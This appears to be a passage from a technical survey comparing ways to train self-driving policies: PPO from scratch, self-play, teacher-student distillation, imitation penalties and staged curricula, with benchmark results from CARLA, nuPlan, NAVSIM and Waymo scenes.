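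Scale made a bigger difference. Going from 10 million to 300 million steps, with much larger batches, raised CaRL's CARLA score from 31 to 64. The longer run took a week on eight GPUs. PlanT, a network that cloned a rule-based expert, scored 62, and the expert scored 73. CaRL hit other vehicles slightly less often than PlanT but twice as often as the expert, which was told in advance what kind of hazard was coming.

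GIGAFLOW, also from 2025, uses self-play. Copies of one policy control all the road users, so the traffic improves as the policy does. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports that GIGAFLOW trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, which would take about 5,000 years to drive at 36 km/h. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists follow the same equations of motion as its cars.

The largest nuPlan result is *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi. Its PPO driver, DriveRL, starts from random weights and trains in up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once on 96 GPUs. The published settings imply about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving, in 21 hours. Serious events incur a penalty and end the drive, while reaching the goal earns a bonus. The reward at each step also includes the product of six scores for safety, rule-following and comfort, so a low score on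 any one reduces the reward for all six.

| Driver | Learned from | Training | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | None | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Flow Planner | Imitation | Recordings | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| DriveMLP | PPO, reward from human paths | 100 million steps | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| CaRL | PPO, reward from rules | 500 million steps | 91.3 | 90.6 |
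| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 1.6 billion km | Not given | 93.8 |
| DriveRL | PPO, reward from rules | About 52 billion steps | 95.2 | 94.3 |

CaRL's figures are those from its own paper. *DriveZero* lists it at 93.9 and 93.1, which would leave DriveRL only about a point ahead.

These scores show that PPO can learn to drive well without first cloning human driving, but they are weaker evidence that it drives more safely than imitation would. The rewards of CaRL and DriveRL measure much the same things as the nuPlan score. Half of DriveRL's training scenes used replayed traffic and half used IDM, the same two kinds of traffic as in the test. A rule-based planner built on IDM also beats every imitation-trained driver in the table, so the benchmark seems to favour orderly rule-following. DriveRL also relies partly on human driving, because its training goals are points that the human driver in the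 log later reached.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a smaller GIGAFLOW-style project that trained policies only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and did worse than GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks. The policies usually turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars giving way.

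Two other projects offer some support for imitation. According to Canevaro and colleagues, *Scaling Is All You Need* (2023) trained a policy by cloning before 2.5 billion steps of reinforcement learning. In Waymax, reinforcement-learning baselines that received only penalties for collisions and leaving the road did worse than cloning. Neither result shows that starting with imitation is necessary. The Waymax baselines used DQN, an older algorithm than PPO, and their reward may have done little to encourage progress. The Waymax results do show that replacing cloning with reinforcement learning can produce a worse driver if the reward or the amount of training is inadequate.

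### Reinforcement learning first, imitation second

Camera images are the main obstacle to running PPO for billions of steps, because a simulator has to draw every frame. Several projects avoid this problem by putting reinforcement learning before imitation. They first use PPO to train a teacher on exact positions and a map, which a simulator can supply very quickly. They then train a student with cameras to imitate the teacher, a step known as distillation.

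Roach used reinforcement learning to train a teacher in CARLA, then trained a student with a single camera to imitate it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained its teacher in 24 hours on eight GPUs. The only route information this teacher received was the commands left, straight, right and unknown, so that it had no more information about the route than the student did.

A trained teacher can also label the situations the student reaches, as DAgger requires. *OPTED* (2026) uses a PPO teacher in this way to fine-tune an existing camera-based driver on its own driving. Safety penalties don't end the teacher's drives, so the teacher also learns how to recover after a mistake.

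In *DriveZero*, by contrast, the student never drives during training. The teacher, DriveRL, produces a path for each recorded scene, and the student learns to predict that path from the camera images. The Xiaomi team tested whether training on these paths worked better than training on human ones. On NAVSIM v1, the student scored 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the team also had the teacher drive to other destinations from the same starting point. The points lost to at-fault collisions then fell by a third compared with human paths, from 1.24 to 0.83. The teacher therefore helped by showing manoeuvres that nobody had recorded, rather than by driving the recorded routes better than people had.

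A student that trains only on recorded scenes can still suffer from covariate shift. The strongest version of DriveZero scored 95.3 on NAVSIM v1, above the human drivers' 94.8. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in reconstructed streets, it completed only 54.5% of each route on average, though this was more than the other drivers in the comparison.

### Adding constraints to the student

Distillation can also build in limits that engineers can inspect. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, trained a teacher by PPO self-play and then replaced its output layer with a small optimiser. At each step the optimiser plans about one second ahead, keeping the car between the road edges and outside an ellipse around each of the four nearest road users. The student learned from the teacher by DAgger, taking over more of the driving as training went on.

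The researchers trained nine students for each of two teachers. The table gives collisions and road departures per vehicle:

| Driver | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo scenes, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
| Its constrained student | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large teacher | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Its constrained student | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The constraints helped most when the teacher was weak or the roads were new. On the Waymo scenes, the large student improved mostly by leaving the road less often. Its off-road rate fell from 0.035 to 0.025, while its collision rate fell only from about 0.024 to 0.021. Training the teacher with PPO took 11.4 hours, and distilling the large student took another two to three.

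These limits are not guarantees. The optimiser can break a constraint and incur a penalty, since sometimes no plan satisfies all of them, and it assumes that other road users keep a constant speed and direction. It also plans only one second ahead. At 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres in that second but needs 24 metres to stop at the braking limit of 4 m/s², so the learned part of the policy still has to slow down early enough for the parked van.

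Reversing the order confines the worst driving during training to the simulator, where the teacher learns by trial and error. The student starts with competent examples, and DriveZero's student can't crash during training. A student's final safety depends on how well it copies the teacher with less information, as with any privileged demonstrator.

### Keeping imitation as a penalty

Self-play can produce agents that drive well with one another but not with people. A reward for arriving safely does not specify which side of the road to use. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. GIGAFLOW addressed the problem through its reward, which has nine separately tuned terms.

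Human-regularised self-play keeps a clone as a reference instead. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first cloned a policy from a small amount of human driving and froze it. They then trained a new policy by PPO from random weights, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The clone entered only through a penalty:

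$$L = L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The divergence here takes the two policies in the opposite order from the penalty usually used in fine-tuning. If the clone always waits behind the van and the PPO policy pulls out half the time, the divergence is 0.69, whereas in the usual order it would be infinite. PPO can therefore add manoeuvres that the clone never makes, and the penalty is large only if it gives up manoeuvres that the clone does make.

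The policies trained for 20 billion steps, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then tested them among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. SMART, the imitation model in the last row, trained on all the available recordings.

| Training | Human driving used | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Reached goal without either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
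| Self-play alone | None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with clone penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play with clone penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play with clone penalty | 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Using thirty minutes of human driving to regularise the policy cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled road departures, so the share of faultless drives hardly changed. The remaining collisions were much milder. About 50 of the unregularised policy's at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with about one for a regularised policy. This is probably partly because the regularised cars drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish, compared with 3.8 for the others.

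Most curricula use a clone both as the starting point for reinforcement learning and as an anchor during it. Cornelisse and colleagues used it only as an anchor, and the finished policies drove far better than the clone did. The researchers didn't test a policy that also started from the clone's weights.

### Staging the task instead of the learning signal

Engineers can give an untrained policy easier tasks first instead of a warm start. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trained a PPO driver in CARLA without demonstrations, in five stages over 500,000 steps. The routes grew from 10–20 metres to 100–150 metres. The limits also tightened, with the time a car could stay on the pavement falling from 2.25 seconds in the second stage to 0.7 in the last. The weight on following the route rose from 0.2 to 1, and the weight on traffic rules rose from 0 to 1.

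The driver reached its goal in all 20 test drives in the final stage. In a separate test, a version without the staged routes or the changing reward succeeded 55% of the time, and versions with only one of the two did worse than the version with both. Each main system was trained only once, and the finished driver ran 35% of the red lights it met. The streets had no other traffic, so the result covers learning to follow a route but not avoiding other road users.

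Penalties can also follow a schedule. Suppose an untrained car gains 2 points for progress before it crashes, then loses 10 for the crash. Standing still scores zero, so a car trained with PPO soon learns not to move. If a crash loses only 1 point at first, trying to drive scores better than standing still. For this reason, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, gradually raised the penalties for collisions, unsafe speed and jerky driving over the first 2% of training. Their policy, trained entirely in a simple simulator, then drove two real vehicles for 17.3 km around a test track without human intervention. Hartmann and Naghizadeh used a similar schedule for their teachers, doubling the collision penalty partway through.

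A fixed set of tasks can become too easy later in training. *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to describe the agent's dangerous moments and a second language model to look for patterns in them. It then generated traffic scenes that targeted those weaknesses. For example, an agent that kept misjudging the gap beside a parked van would get more such gaps to practise on. This method could be used after a cloning stage as well as in place of one.

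### When each route suits

Cloning first makes most sense when good recordings exist and simulation is slow, as it is with realistic camera images. CIRL's 300,000 steps of reinforcement learning would be far too few for the methods that start from random weights. With a fast simulator that supplies positions and maps, training PPO from random weights is a serious alternative. It avoids the clone's blind spots and the risk of damaging the clone when reinforcement learning begins. However, it needs a carefully tested reward, because the agent has no earlier behaviour to fall back on.

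The reversed order is the natural choice when such a simulator is available but the finished car must drive from cameras. A human anchor is worth adding when the car will share the road with people, and half an hour of recordings may be enough for it. Staged tasks suit vehicles and terrain with few driving recordings.
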